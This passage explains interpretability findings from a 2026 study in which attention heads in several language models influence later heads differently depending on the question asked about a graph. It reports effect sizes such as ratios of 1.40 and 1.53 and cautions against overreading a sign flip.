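Later layers can also respond differently to the same output. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models facts about which points in a graph are connected, then varied only the question. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, one head's influence on a later head changed from −0.0145 to +0.00101 when the question changed. The sign flipped, but the second number is so close to zero that it is more accurate to say the influence almost disappeared. These numbers also measure an effect on another head's output, so they don't show whether either head promotes the answer.

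In a second, more informative experiment from the study, Mohapatra and Bassett fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B on graph tasks, then asked them whether two connections were both present. They made the same change to one head's output in two contexts, one where the fact behind the change could affect the answer and one where it couldn't. The mean squared response of a later head was 1.40 times as large in the first context for Gemma and 1.53 times for Qwen. Since the change was identical, the difference must come from how the rest of the model responded to it.
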